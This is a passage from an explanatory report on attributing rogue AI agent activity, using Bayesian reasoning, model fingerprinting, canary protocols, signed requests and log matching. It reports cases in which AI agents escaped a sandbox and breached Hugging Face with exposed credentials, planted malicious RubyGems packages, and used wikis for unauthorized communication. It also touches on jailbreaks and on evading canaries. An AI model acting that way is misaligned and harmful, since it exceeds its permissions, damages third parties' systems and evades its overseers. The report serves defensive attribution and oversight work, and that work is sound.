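This multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent among true cases and among false cases. For example, false cases with misleading names must be no more likely than other false cases to have misleading tasks. Both would then appear in 20% × 10% = 2% of false cases. But a forger who wants to imitate the company will probably fake both. If both appear in 6% of false cases instead, and still in 60% × 40% = 24% of true ones, their combined ratio is 24/6 = 4, not 12.

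The calculation becomes 1/4 × 4 × 10 = 10, so the odds are 10:1 and the probability is about 91%. The chance of naming the wrong company has risen from about 3% to about 9%, although the analyst's clues have not changed.

Whether clues are independent matters more than how many there are, because repeated clues from one source add very little. An analyst who treated ten usernames as independent clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would multiply the odds by 59,049. But one person with a script could have chosen all ten, or all 3,700. Once the analyst accounts for that possibility, further names hardly change the odds. A clue from an unrelated source with a ratio of 3 would still triple them, from 10:1 to 30:1.

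The same test applies to the visit and stop. On DseWiki, the names may have caused the visit, since staff could have found the pages by searching for the company's name. An analyst should therefore ask how likely the visit and stop would be in a false case that already has those names. If that likelihood is 10% rather than 5%, the ratio falls to 5 and the odds to 5:1, a probability of about 83%.

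The result also depends on the starting odds. With the dependent clues above, starting odds of 1:20 become 2:1 (67%), while starting odds of 1:1 become 40:1 (about 98%). By September 2026, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents attacked Hugging Face. That was a good reason to raise the starting odds for OpenAI on DseWiki, but it was not direct evidence about the wiki. Fortune reported that researchers thought the two groups of agents were separate, because the wiki agents had permission to access the web while the Hugging Face attackers had escaped a sandbox.

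Nobody has measured likelihood ratios for most of these clues, so a published "97%" would suggest more precision than the evidence allows. The calculation is more useful for finding the assumption the conclusion depends on, which in this example is that few other explanations would account for both a visit and a stop.

### Testing the rival explanations

A clue that rules out one explanation may do little to rule out another. In the DseWiki case, three alternative explanations should therefore be tested separately: a hoax, another deployer using OpenAI's model, and a different company's model using OpenAI's name.

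DseWiki was a poor place for a hoax, although a hoaxer could have written the names and copied the style of an AI test. Von Arx and colleagues note that the wiki had received only 20 edits in the previous decade, and they found the agents' posts only because they were searching for such activity. A hoaxer would have had to post thousands of detailed messages about public statistics for almost no audience, and arrange visits from OpenAI's page-fetching tool within minutes of the edits.

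The stop does not rule out a hoax. The researchers warn that the site publicly logs visitors' addresses, so a hoaxer could have noticed OpenAI's visit and stopped the next day. This would take close attention and some knowledge of address registries. The hoax explanation needs several such efforts, and there is no sign that a hoaxer tried to publicise the result. Planted evidence of this kind, known as a false flag, is a greater worry when somebody stands to gain from the accusation.

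It is unlikely that a different company's model used OpenAI's name by mistake, though models sometimes do this when asked who made them. Such a mistake would explain the names and fit the Azure addresses, but it would not explain why OpenAI's tool kept visiting the pages, unless the agents were also using an OpenAI product. It also would not explain why the agents stopped, because OpenAI cannot switch off a model that another company runs.

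The possibility that another deployer was using OpenAI's model is much harder to rule out. Its agents could use the same names, rent computers from Azure and trigger the same page-fetching tool. OpenAI could then have discovered the activity and suspended the account, which would produce the same visit and stop. Suppose that, in the invented calculation, the visit and stop were only twice as likely if OpenAI ran the agents itself as if another deployer did. With everything else unchanged, the odds for the developer claim would be 1/4 × 4 × 2 = 2:1, or 67%.

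Von Arx and colleagues consider this explanation but think internal deployment is more likely, for several reasons. First, customers can use Codex, OpenAI's coding product, on cloud machines, but the researchers say customers cannot start those machines automatically, which activity on this scale would require. This is evidence against ordinary Codex use, but the researchers acknowledge that a customer could have set up its own sandboxes on Azure and connected them to OpenAI's models.

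Their next argument is that running so many agents for six weeks would be unusual and expensive for anyone outside an AI company. That excludes most individuals but not every business or research group. For example, a contractor testing models for OpenAI would have had the money and a reason to run unpublished tests.

They also argue that OpenAI's safeguards for outside customers would probably have blocked at least one of the agents' attempts to exploit the wiki. The strength of this argument depends on how reliable the safeguards are and whether any customers have looser ones, both of which are hard for outsiders to check.

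These reasons make internal deployment the better explanation, but it is less firmly supported than the developer claim. Before 5 September, the fairest conclusion was that the agents very probably used an OpenAI model and that OpenAI probably ran them. The company's reference to "our agents" then provided stronger evidence for the deployer claim than thousands more posts could have.

### Linking further sites to the same agents

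The published DseWiki posts allowed other investigators to search for matching activity elsewhere. Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, published on 9 September, describes findings from six individuals or groups. Many matched strings of data on DseWiki with identical strings left on other sites at about the same time. Others compared usernames or looked for the same obscure questions, such as cancer prevalence in Iowa. In some cases, they also traced activity to Azure addresses.

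The investigators agreed that there were more than ten additional sites. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a Californian non-profit, counted 18, while Von Arx's group had credible reports of 23. Reuters could not verify each one. Axios reported that Swarmchasers, a volunteer group, had counted at least 14, and that most of the new sites had not been traced to any company.

Investigators who started from the DseWiki posts can independently confirm that two sites share a pattern, but they all relied on the same original attribution for the link to OpenAI.

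Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer, made some of the most detailed comparisons. According to Inc. Russia, he found one US Securities and Exchange Commission web address written ten different ways on a Massachusetts school's wiki. The address also appeared in the public statistics of a University of Toronto link shortener. A Polish site and a video-game wiki both linked to the same two US budget documents, with matching file and folder numbers.

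Such matches vary in strength. A link to a well-known government page is weak evidence, because unrelated people may want the same page. Several obscure file numbers together are stronger evidence. An unusual error or an invented code would be stronger still, because two unrelated groups would be unlikely to produce the same one by chance.

DeGraff also found nearly 120 messages on the Polish site about collecting cancer statistics from Iowa. Most dated from 16 June, the day activity on DseWiki jumped. The phrases the agents used to pass work to one another resembled those in thousands of DseWiki edits. The shared date, subject and phrasing are strong evidence that the same group used both sites. However, one deployer could have given the same task to two separate groups of agents on the same day, so the three clues are not fully independent.

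The dates also help to exclude copycats. After 4 September, anyone could download the DseWiki posts and paste parts of them into another website. A matching message from June could not have been copied this way, provided that the other site's edit history is reliable. Matches that predate publication therefore deserve more weight.

To make an attribution this way, the analyst first links the new site to DseWiki and then relies on the link between DseWiki and OpenAI. Suppose, for illustration, that the first link has a 90% chance of being correct, and the second has a 97% chance if the first is correct. The chance that both are correct is then about 87%. OpenAI's admission makes the second link much more certain but does not affect the first. If the first link is wrong, the new site may still be connected to OpenAI, but the analyst needs other evidence to show it.

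Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) soon applied the same method beyond wikis. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems*, they examined hundreds of malicious packages that appeared on 11 May in RubyGems, the package registry for the Ruby programming language. They believed that internal OpenAI agents had written the packages, and cited a significant overlap with the DseWiki tasks.

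In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) identified three clues pointing to OpenAI. Many packages had "oai" in their name, author field or email address. The agents looked for similar files and used similar methods to the agents on DseWiki. The code also appeared to come from a language model. Willison found the similarity of the tasks most convincing, particularly because OpenAI had confirmed that the DseWiki agents were its own.

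His preference is sound because anyone can add "oai" to a package, and code written by a language model supports only the system claim. The overlap in tasks is harder to dismiss. The packages appeared 13 days before the agents first succeeded in writing to DseWiki, so nobody could have copied the tasks from there. Von Arx and colleagues also date the earliest known attempt to edit a public wiki to 11 May, the day the packages appeared. These dates rule out a copycat, though another deployer could have had the same unpublished tasks.

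Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in Transluce's report *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, linked only "at least some" of the activity to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI. They did not attribute the rest of their roughly 30,000 scans.

Site owners can add evidence from their own systems, but this does not always remove the uncertainty. In *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026), the Wikimedia Foundation reported test edits, attempts to misuse a note-taking tool and millions of automated requests. It said it could confirm some activity by OpenAI agents, but for the individual kinds of activity it wrote that it "believed" OpenAI operated the agents, or that this was likely. Although the foundation hosts the websites and has its own security teams, it expressed concern about how difficult the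 activity was to attribute.

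## Tests that identify the model or the account

When names, addresses and timing don't settle a case, an analyst can test the agent. Passive tests use only what the agent has already written. In an active test, someone places a marker where the agent will read it, then looks for the marker elsewhere. Some agents identify themselves in every web request, and a site owner can check this identification. An agent's writing may show which model produced it, but only the company that hosts the model can say whose account the agent used.

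### Fingerprinting a model from its output

Fingerprinting uses measurable features of an output to infer which model produced it. *AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes a fingerprint, which comes from the model's characteristics, from a watermark, which someone embeds on purpose. An outside observer can therefore try fingerprinting without the developer's help.

The analyst collects sample texts from each candidate model. A program measures features such as word choice, grammar, punctuation and layout, and learns which combinations are typical of each model. It then compares the unknown text with these patterns and picks the closest candidate.

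In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tested whether a program could identify which of eight models, each from a different family, had produced a response. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The program was right for 81% of responses, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing. They then altered the responses to see how much of the fingerprint remained.

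| Text given to the program | Right model named |
|---|---|
| Unaltered response | 81% |
| Fully paraphrased by a language model | 72% |
| Stripped of opening and closing words, formatting, capitals and punctuation | 67% |
| Paraphrased and stripped | 56% |

A harness may similarly alter a model's output before it reaches a website, for example by trimming it or forcing it into a template. Shorter texts also contain less evidence. Accuracy fell to between 22% and 27% with only 50 words of paraphrased and stripped text.

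The program's accuracy also depends on the task. When Modarres and colleagues tested it on prompts outside its training data, it was right for 95% of arguments and advice and 88% of creative writing. It was right for only 36% of rewriting tasks and 39% of tasks that combined several sources, both of which leave a model less freedom in what it writes. The DseWiki agents mostly passed on answers about public statistics, so their posts probably belong with the harder tasks.

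Results can look better when an analyst has a whole conversation. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) identified with 98% accuracy which of six models was behind an agent after a few turns of ordinary talk. The agents worked under 40 different system prompts, the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model. But the researchers had about 1,000 labelled conversations for each combination of model and prompt, and they tested their program on conversations from the same collection. An outside observer rarely has samples made with the agent's harness.

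White and colleagues also built a test that needs no such samples, because it only checks whether two conversations came from the same agent. Given one pair of conversations with the same unfamiliar prompt and one pair with different prompts, it ranked the matching pair higher 77% of the time. With 50 conversations per agent, this rose to 94%. The test can link two scam accounts without identifying the model behind either.

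Telling models in the same family apart is harder than telling families apart. Modarres and colleagues compared pairs of Meta's Llama models, and their program chose correctly between 61% and 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also fine-tuned two models, training them further on a narrower set of examples. Stronger fine-tuning made a copy easier to distinguish from the original, but copies of the Llama model with slightly different amounts of fine-tuning remained almost indistinguishable. An analyst may therefore have good evidence that a text came from a Llama model but poor evidence of which version.

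**Unseen models.** A program that chooses among eight candidates will name one of the eight even if a ninth wrote the text. Modarres and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation assumes a closed list and that real investigations may involve unknown models. This limitation matters most for unreleased models, which outsiders can't sample.

A program can be set to give no answer when no candidate fits well, but that is unreliable too. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) tested this on image generators, with 17 as candidates and 10 withheld. Given one image from a candidate and one from a withheld generator, the program gave the candidate's image a higher confidence score about 90% of the time. Fine-tuned relatives of the candidates were the hardest to reject, and the program attributed images from three withheld generators, including DALL·E 3, to candidates with high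 confidence. Results for text may differ, but an unreleased model from a known company is also closely related to candidate models, so it may be hard to reject.

A fingerprint that works on familiar models may still fail on others. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) examined a fingerprint based on how many tokens, or pieces of text, a service counts in a prompt. It worked perfectly on the models used to develop it. On models kept back for the final test, it gave a usable measurement for only half, and it recognised only half of the related pairs it could measure. An analyst relying on a fingerprint should ask whether its makers fixed their threshold before seeing the final test data.

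An observer who can question an agent directly can also put the same short question to every candidate model and compare the answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compared single-token answers from 165 models and assigned a model to its documented family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. Checking only whether a service was running the model it advertised had an error rate of 7.3%. A wiki owner who has only a few saved posts can't use this method.

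### Using one language model to recognise another

Analysts can now ask a frontier model who wrote a text instead of training a program to identify the author. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tests this on stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models made by 11 companies and research groups. The judging model received one text and no list of candidates.

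Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight developers, the judges were right at most 35% of the time. They usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for OpenAI's GPT.

Desai and colleagues suggest that this may be due to distillation, in which a model is trained on another model's output and can pick up its style. If so, a judge that answers "Claude" may be recognising Claude's influence on a different company's model. The 98% is the share of texts from three large companies that the judge recognised. An investigator needs to know what share of the texts labelled "Anthropic" really came from Anthropic, which depends on how many of the texts tested came from Kimi.

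Related models can sometimes be told apart. Modarres and colleagues compared three distilled models with the larger models they were distilled from, and their program distinguished the two models in each pair with 75%, 78% and nearly 100% accuracy. However, they had samples from both models in each pair. Someone who has never considered Kimi as a candidate would not have Kimi samples to compare.

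The same judges are much more reliable on the system claim, that an AI system rather than a person produced the text. Desai and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts written by people. The texts averaged 751 words, far longer than a username or a typical edit note. A person can also publish text that a model wrote, so detecting AI-written text doesn't establish that an agent posted it.

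### When a model gives the wrong name

Asking the agent to identify itself is easier than any of these tests, and some agents do so unprompted, as many did in their usernames on DseWiki. But models often misidentify themselves. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) calls this identity confusion and distinguishes types that include giving another model's name and naming the wrong maker.

*Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models (26.8%) named the wrong developer. Five named OpenAI, four Anthropic and four DeepSeek, with some naming more than one. Those that named OpenAI included models from the Allen Institute for AI and ByteDance. *STEMMA* (2026), which used prompts designed to make models misstate their identity, likewise found that most false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

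Some models identify themselves much more reliably than others. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models named their own family correctly in 314 of 320 trials, gave a wrong or confused answer in four and refused in two. Older models without the reasoning step seemed unable to identify themselves reliably.

Most errors therefore occur when a smaller company's model outputs a large company's name as its developer. Large companies' models usually output the correct name. Output that identifies an agent as an OpenAI model could come from either kind of model, so it is weaker evidence than the large companies' own accuracy would suggest. Output that names an obscure developer is probably stronger evidence, because few other models would have picked up that name by accident.

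A language model can name the wrong developer because it learns to produce text like its training text and has no separate record of who built it. If that text includes many replies in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT, the model may learn to do the same. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) notes that this can happen without deliberate distillation, because developers collect much of their training data from the public internet, where other models' output is common. Deliberate distillation does not make the error inevitable. Microsoft designed Phi-4 to learn from GPT, but it did not have the highest score on the test for this confusion, which the paper attributes to carefully selected data.

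A model distilled from Claude's output may both write like Claude and call itself Claude, so an analyst who multiplies the likelihood ratios for style and name counts one cause twice. A deployer can also use the system prompt to tell a model that it is some other model. This changes the name the model gives but may leave much of its style intact, so a mismatch between name and style is worth following up.

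### What a positive result is worth

Even an accurate test can be wrong about a large share of the agents it flags. Suppose 10% of agents use a certain model, and a test flags 95% of those agents and 5% of the rest. About 32% of the agents it flags would then be using other models.

Among 1,000 agents, 100 use the model, and the test flags 95 of them. It also flags 45 of the 900 that don't use the model. Of the 140 flagged agents, 95 use the model, so the probability that a flagged agent uses it is about 68%. Nearly one in three flags is false, although most people would call this test "95% accurate".

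Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The likelihood ratio is 95/5 = 19 and the starting odds are 1:9, so the final odds are 19:9. The probability would be about 16% if only 1% of agents used the model, and 95% if half of them did.

The starting figure should be based on the agents that could have left this particular trace. A model's share of all agents worldwide is a poor guide to its share of the agents that visit a German programming wiki. Other evidence, such as visits from a company's own addresses, can justify a higher starting figure, but the analyst must not count it again at the end.

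The 5% false-flag rate also doesn't apply equally to all the other models. Suppose 100 of the 900 other agents use a model distilled from the one in question, and the test wrongly flags 60 of them. It also flags 5% of the remaining 800, which is 40. That makes 100 false flags against 95 true ones, so a flagged agent is slightly more likely than not to be using a different model. Testing more text from the same agent would not help much, because the distilled model would keep writing in the style it learned from the original.

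### Planting a canary

A fingerprint can at best identify the model, which thousands of customers may share. Chocron and colleagues designed a canary protocol to find the customer. A canary is a unique marker planted where an agent will read it, so that it can later be found in logs or output. The protocol works because an agent that uses a hosted model has to send what it reads to the host.

1. **Planting.** A victim reports the agent to what Chocron and colleagues call an authority. This may be a police force, a platform's abuse team, an infrastructure provider or another accountable organisation that the host recognises. The authority places the canary in something the agent will read. If the agent accepts messages, the authority can send one. Otherwise it has to predict where the agent will go next and leave the canary there.
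2. **Request.** The authority notes when the agent read the canary. It sends the canary and a narrow time window to every participating host, since it may not know which one the agent uses.
3. **Search.** Each host searches the inputs of all sessions that were active in the window. The authority sees nothing from unrelated sessions.
4. **Result.** The host gets a ranked list of matching sessions, each tied to an account. It can warn, slow down or suspend the account, or pass the matches to the authority for investigation or legal process.

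In the invented Tarnwick case, an agent that signed itself "TarnwickResearcher" was filling a wiki with car-part prices. With the wiki owner's agreement, an authority could add a fictitious brake part numbered "BK-7Q4-2291" to a page the agent keeps visiting. If Tarnwick finds that number in one customer's session two seconds after the visit, the model ran on Tarnwick's service. The account belongs to the car-parts dealer, so the dealer almost certainly deployed the agent, and the wiki's owner has a good reason to stop blaming Tarnwick for the edits.

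Chocron and colleagues call an exact string of characters, such as a part number, a lexical canary. The search recovered every string they put into a conversation or a response from a test server when the deployer was not filtering the agent's input. On the web, the main risk was that ordinary software would discard the string before it reached the model. This happened less often to strings in visible text and filenames than to those in hidden page data.

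Lexical canaries fail if software rewords the text before it reaches the model. A deployer may do this to avoid being traced, but it can also happen by accident, as when a voice agent mistranscribes a reference number or a harness summarises a long history. The alternative is a semantic canary, a property of the content's meaning, style or structure, such as a caller's mood or the purpose of a web page. Because many sessions share any single property, the authority plants a secret combination of them and the host looks for sessions that contain enough of those properties.

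The results below are for tests with five planted properties. The host had to find four of them, or three in conversations. In the third column of results, software rephrased everything the agent read. In the last column, the software had the full list of possible properties, but not the authority's selection, and rewrote each listed property it found.

| Setting | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Found after rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting |
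|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

Rewriting has drawbacks for the deployer. In a conversation with nine planted properties, targeted rewriting doubled the length of messages and lost more than a quarter of the names and numbers in them.

The base-rate problem also applies to the host's logs. If 10,000 conversations were active in the window and only one was the agent's, a false-match rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 innocent matches. Chocron and colleagues report a stricter setting, with nine properties planted and six required, that cuts the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 innocent matches, but finds only 79% of the marked conversations. A semantic match is therefore a lead for the host to review, and suspending an account on one match alone would be reckless.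 Planting a fresh combination and looking for accounts that match both times should shorten the list. A long random string almost entirely avoids the problem because no other session is likely to contain it.

Chocron and colleagues ran these tests on synthetic conversations, stored web pages and purpose-built hacking exercises, not on a commercial host's live records. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to recognise.

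The protocol finds nothing if:

- the agent never reads the canary;
- software removes or rewrites it before the model receives it;
- the deployer runs the model on its own machines;
- the host has already deleted its records, or does not take part.

An empty result from a canary test is weak evidence that a host was not involved. The test also works only while the agent is still visiting the site, so it would not have helped the researchers who began studying DseWiki after the edits had stopped.

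An outside observer can place a unique string on their own page without anyone's permission. If the string appears on another website, that is evidence of a link between the two sites. Finding the account requires the host's cooperation, because only the host's records link sessions to accounts. Chocron and colleagues point out that a watermark can't replace those records, since it identifies only the model.

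The protocol also depends on the host answering honestly, which is a reasonable assumption when the suspect is a customer. But if the host itself is the suspected deployer, outsiders can't check its reply that it found nothing. The search would also have to cover internal training and testing, which may not run through customer accounts.

### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

An observer can sometimes test an attribution by using the suspect's public product. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (August 2025) describes such a test. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and sells them tools for blocking bots. Perplexity runs a search service that uses AI to answer questions. Some of Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity could still describe their pages after they had blocked both of its declared crawlers,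 the programs it uses to fetch pages.

Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed and that nobody had published anywhere. Each domain's robots.txt file, which lists what automated visitors may fetch, barred all of them. Cloudflare also blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. When Cloudflare staff asked Perplexity about the domains, it still gave detailed information about the pages' contents.

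Cloudflare attributed the visits to software that identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser and used IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range. It then looked for the same pattern across its network and estimated 3 to 6 million such requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared crawler.

Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed the 3 to 6 million requests to it. Perplexity said they were unrelated traffic from BrowserBase, a company that rents out browsers for AI agents, and that it used BrowserBase only occasionally. It added that its agents fetch a page only when a user's request requires it.

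The reply answers only part of the accusation. The unpublished domains work much like canaries, since their content existed nowhere else. It reappeared in Perplexity's answers, so Perplexity must have obtained it, either with its own software or through a supplier. Cloudflare also reported that when it blocked the undeclared visitor, the answers became vaguer and lost details of the original pages. That is good evidence that this visitor was supplying Perplexity, and renting the browser from BrowserBase would not change who requested the page.

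The daily total is less well supported. To get from a few test domains to millions of requests, Cloudflare had to recognise the same visitor elsewhere, and it described its fingerprint only as a combination of machine learning and network signals. If the fingerprint actually identified BrowserBase's browsers, the total would have included traffic from every other BrowserBase customer. The published account doesn't show whether this happened. Cloudflare also had a commercial interest in the finding. It predicted that the behaviour would change as soon as it published, so nobody could expect to repeat the measurement.

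For comparison, Cloudflare asked ChatGPT about its test domains in the same way. OpenAI's page-fetching tool read the robots.txt file and stopped, and no other visitor followed. This makes it less likely that the undeclared visits were background traffic that any new domain would attract.

Perplexity's service obtained content from sites that had blocked its declared crawlers. Cloudflare attributed another 3 to 6 million requests a day to Perplexity, but Perplexity denied the attribution.

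### Declared identity and signed requests

Much of that argument was about who sent a request. Three kinds of declaration are meant to identify the sender, and they differ in how easily someone else can copy them.

The oldest test checks the user-agent string, the name that software sends with each request, which anyone can copy. Meunier and Major (2026) write in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an honest agent may present itself as an ordinary browser because some pages display properly only when the string names a browser they support. A false or generic string is therefore not in itself a sign of deceit.

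Many companies also publish the IP address ranges their agents use, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT-User. Addresses are harder to fake than names, but Meunier and Major warn that a list can mislead when the company rents its addresses. The cloud provider and the agent's company then both list the same address, and little ties the company's list to whoever is renting the machine at the time. Analysts should save a copy of the list with the log so they can compare each visit with the list as it stood that day.

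Meunier and Major's Web Bot Auth scheme replaces the list with a cryptographic signature. The agent's operator keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the web address. The website receiving the request fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. Someone without the private key can copy the web address but can't produce a new valid signature.

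A valid signature shows that someone holding a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, or whether the agent is harmless or had permission. If the address is on a company's well-known domain, the signature ties the request to that company's keys, but does not show whether the company or one of its customers gave the agent its task.

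The minimum signature covers the name of the website but not the page, the action or the content sent. Someone who intercepts such a signature could reuse it on the same website with different content until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and they let signers cover more of the request, including the content. A wiki owner with a signed edit should therefore check what the signature covered before saying that the signer wrote the text. The owner should also save the public key, because operators replace their keys and remove the old ones.

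Christopher Patton, who works at Cloudflare, wrote to a standards mailing list that he and a colleague were concerned the scheme might not be secure enough for this purpose. To prevent such reuse, they proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copied signature would not work on any other connection.

A request can carry two signatures, one from an agent and one from the rented browser it uses. This would help in a dispute like the one over BrowserBase, because the browser company's signature alone identifies the supplier but not the customer. Meunier and Major note that even when both are present, the browser's signature shows only that the browser forwarded a request bearing the agent's signature.

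| Declaration | What it proves | What it leaves open | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | The sender chose to send this text | Whether the text is true | Very common |
| Published address range | The request came from a listed address | Which customer or employee caused it; who rented a cloud address that day | Common among large AI companies |
| Web Bot Auth signature | A holder of the published key signed the covered parts | Who operates the agent and why; anything the signature did not cover | Early, in a few products |

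In September 2026, Web Bot Auth was still an active draft by Meunier and Major in a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical rules. Cloudflare had reported in August 2025 that ChatGPT Agent was already signing its requests. The blog post *web-bot-auth*, a weak source, lists Google as experimenting with signatures, and Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel as able to check them. It gives no figure for how much agent traffic is signed.

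Most web requests carry no signature, whoever sends them. Meunier and Major write that a website learns nothing about the sender from an unsigned request, including whether it is a person or a machine. Signing is voluntary, and the scheme is meant for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

An unsigned visitor could still be OpenAI's. The company signs ChatGPT Agent's requests, but that doesn't show whether requests are also signed when they come from agents in training or under evaluation, or from a customer's agent that uses an OpenAI model with its own browser. A failed check doesn't prove that a signature is wrong, either, because the website may have been unable to fetch the key while the operator's server was down. Meunier and Major advise recording that outcome as "unverified", separately from a wrong signature.

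## Confirmation from those who hold the logs

Fingerprints and signatures can link an agent to a likely model or to one company's keys. To find out which run left a particular trace, someone has to search the records of the company that hosted or ran the agent. Those records may include the model version, the task, every tool call and the model's written reasoning between calls.

Internal records also help investigators count the agents, which is hard to do from outside. During the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the platform's staff recorded more than 17,000 events and described one agent framework working through many short-lived sandboxes. Using OpenAI's records, METR counted about 700 agents that took part. OpenAI's technical report on the incident also separates the agents' actions by model.

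Aviation, healthcare and industrial operations have formal reporting systems that collect extensive data on accidents and near misses, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). A wiki owner who suspects that an AI company's agent was active on the site usually has to write to the company instead, and a carelessly worded request can make the answer almost useless.

### How to ask for a match

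A good request gives the company enough detail to find the activity, but not so much that someone without any records could answer it.

1. Write to whoever holds the records. For a hosted model this is the host, which may not be the developer.
2. Send the search terms: a start and end time in UTC, the source addresses, the site the agent visited and one or two unusual strings that it read or wrote.
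3. Hold back several unpublished details that the company's records should contain, such as the text of a deleted message. Put them in a file and send its hash to a third party first, so that nobody can later claim the observer chose them to fit the answer.
4. Ask an open question, such as "What did the agent do between 09:30 and 09:40?" Anyone can answer "Was this your agent?" without looking.
5. Include a second time window in which nothing happened. A company that reports a match for both windows has searched too loosely.
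6. Ask which records the company searched, how far back they go, and whether they include internal training and evaluation.

Access keys make excellent search terms, but nobody should send them around in readable form. Two organisations can compare hashes of the keys instead.

In the hypothetical Tarnwick case, the wiki's owner could send Tarnwick the account name and the time window, 09:14 to 09:52 UTC, but hold back three details: the page the agent read before its first edit, a page it tried and failed to create, and the name of another wiki it mentioned in a deleted message. Suppose someone without the records has a 1 in 20 chance of guessing each detail, while someone with the records gets each one right 95% of the time.

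If the answers are independent, a guesser gets all three right once in 8,000 attempts, and a company with the records does so about 86% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 19 × 19 × 19 = 6,859. If the owner had already published all three details, the ratio would be close to 1, because anyone could have copied them.

Outsiders can catch a false confirmation by withholding some details of the activity and checking whether the host can supply them. As with the canary protocol, though, they cannot check a denial when the host is itself the suspect.

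### The Hugging Face intrusion, day by day

Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous agent system had driven the whole intrusion, apparently using a harness made for security research. The company did not know which model the agents used, but suggested "a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one". A jailbroken model is one that somebody has manipulated into ignoring its safety rules.

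On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. OpenAI already held records of the agents' runs. Its staff had linked suspicious network activity to the same evaluation on 27 June and found an internal package server compromised on 5 July. Even so, if Hugging Face had asked that day whether OpenAI's agents were responsible, an honest employee would probably have said there was no sign of it.

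On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. They did not yet see any connection with Hugging Face, and OpenAI later concluded that the activity behind the alert had not contributed to the intrusion.

OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection on 20 July. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had kept in an account on another company's storage service. They contacted Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's internal package server.

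None of these details was in Hugging Face's public disclosure, so OpenAI could not have copied them from there. The credentials and the storage account are weaker evidence than the hostname, because a second intruder could have found them too. Agents had found some Hugging Face credentials in public and had entered the storage account with another exposed credential. The hostname is better evidence because few people outside OpenAI would have had reason to use it or even know it. It is unclear which company mentioned the hostname first, but Hugging Face had its own records to check it against.

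The time window mattered too. OpenAI's agents had also used exposed Hugging Face credentials on 13 and 26 May, during training and other research. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected to the July intrusion. If Hugging Face had asked only whether OpenAI's agents had ever used such credentials, a true answer could have led it to attribute the intrusion to the wrong run.

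OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models, which it was evaluating internally, were responsible for the breach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saying his company strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent".

| Date in 2026 | Event | Which of the five claims changed |
|---|---|---|
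| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | System: autonomous agents. Model, developer and deployer: unknown. Intent: Hugging Face writes of an "attacker" and has informed law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | None |
| 19 July | OpenAI investigates an internal alert | None, because nobody has linked the alert to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The companies compare evidence | Model, developer and deployer: probably OpenAI's models, run by OpenAI, though the public does not know |
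| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | Model, developer and deployer: publicly admitted. Intent: OpenAI denies intending the intrusion |
| 26 August | METR and OpenAI publish their reports | Model: more detail on the part each model played. Intent: the agents' reasoning supports OpenAI's denial |

The model, developer and deployer claims changed together because these were internal runs, with OpenAI as developer, host and deployer.

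The activity came from OpenAI testing its own models, a possibility Hugging Face had not mentioned. Hugging Face had considered an outsider who defeated a model's safeguards and an outsider who chose a model without any, and neither suggestion was right. An internal research model, which OpenAI says it did not intend to release, carried out most of the activity. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was available to customers as a hosted model, but nobody had jailbroken the version in the evaluation. OpenAI had deliberately reduced its safeguards to measure its abilities. Any list of candidates should now include a developer testing its own model.

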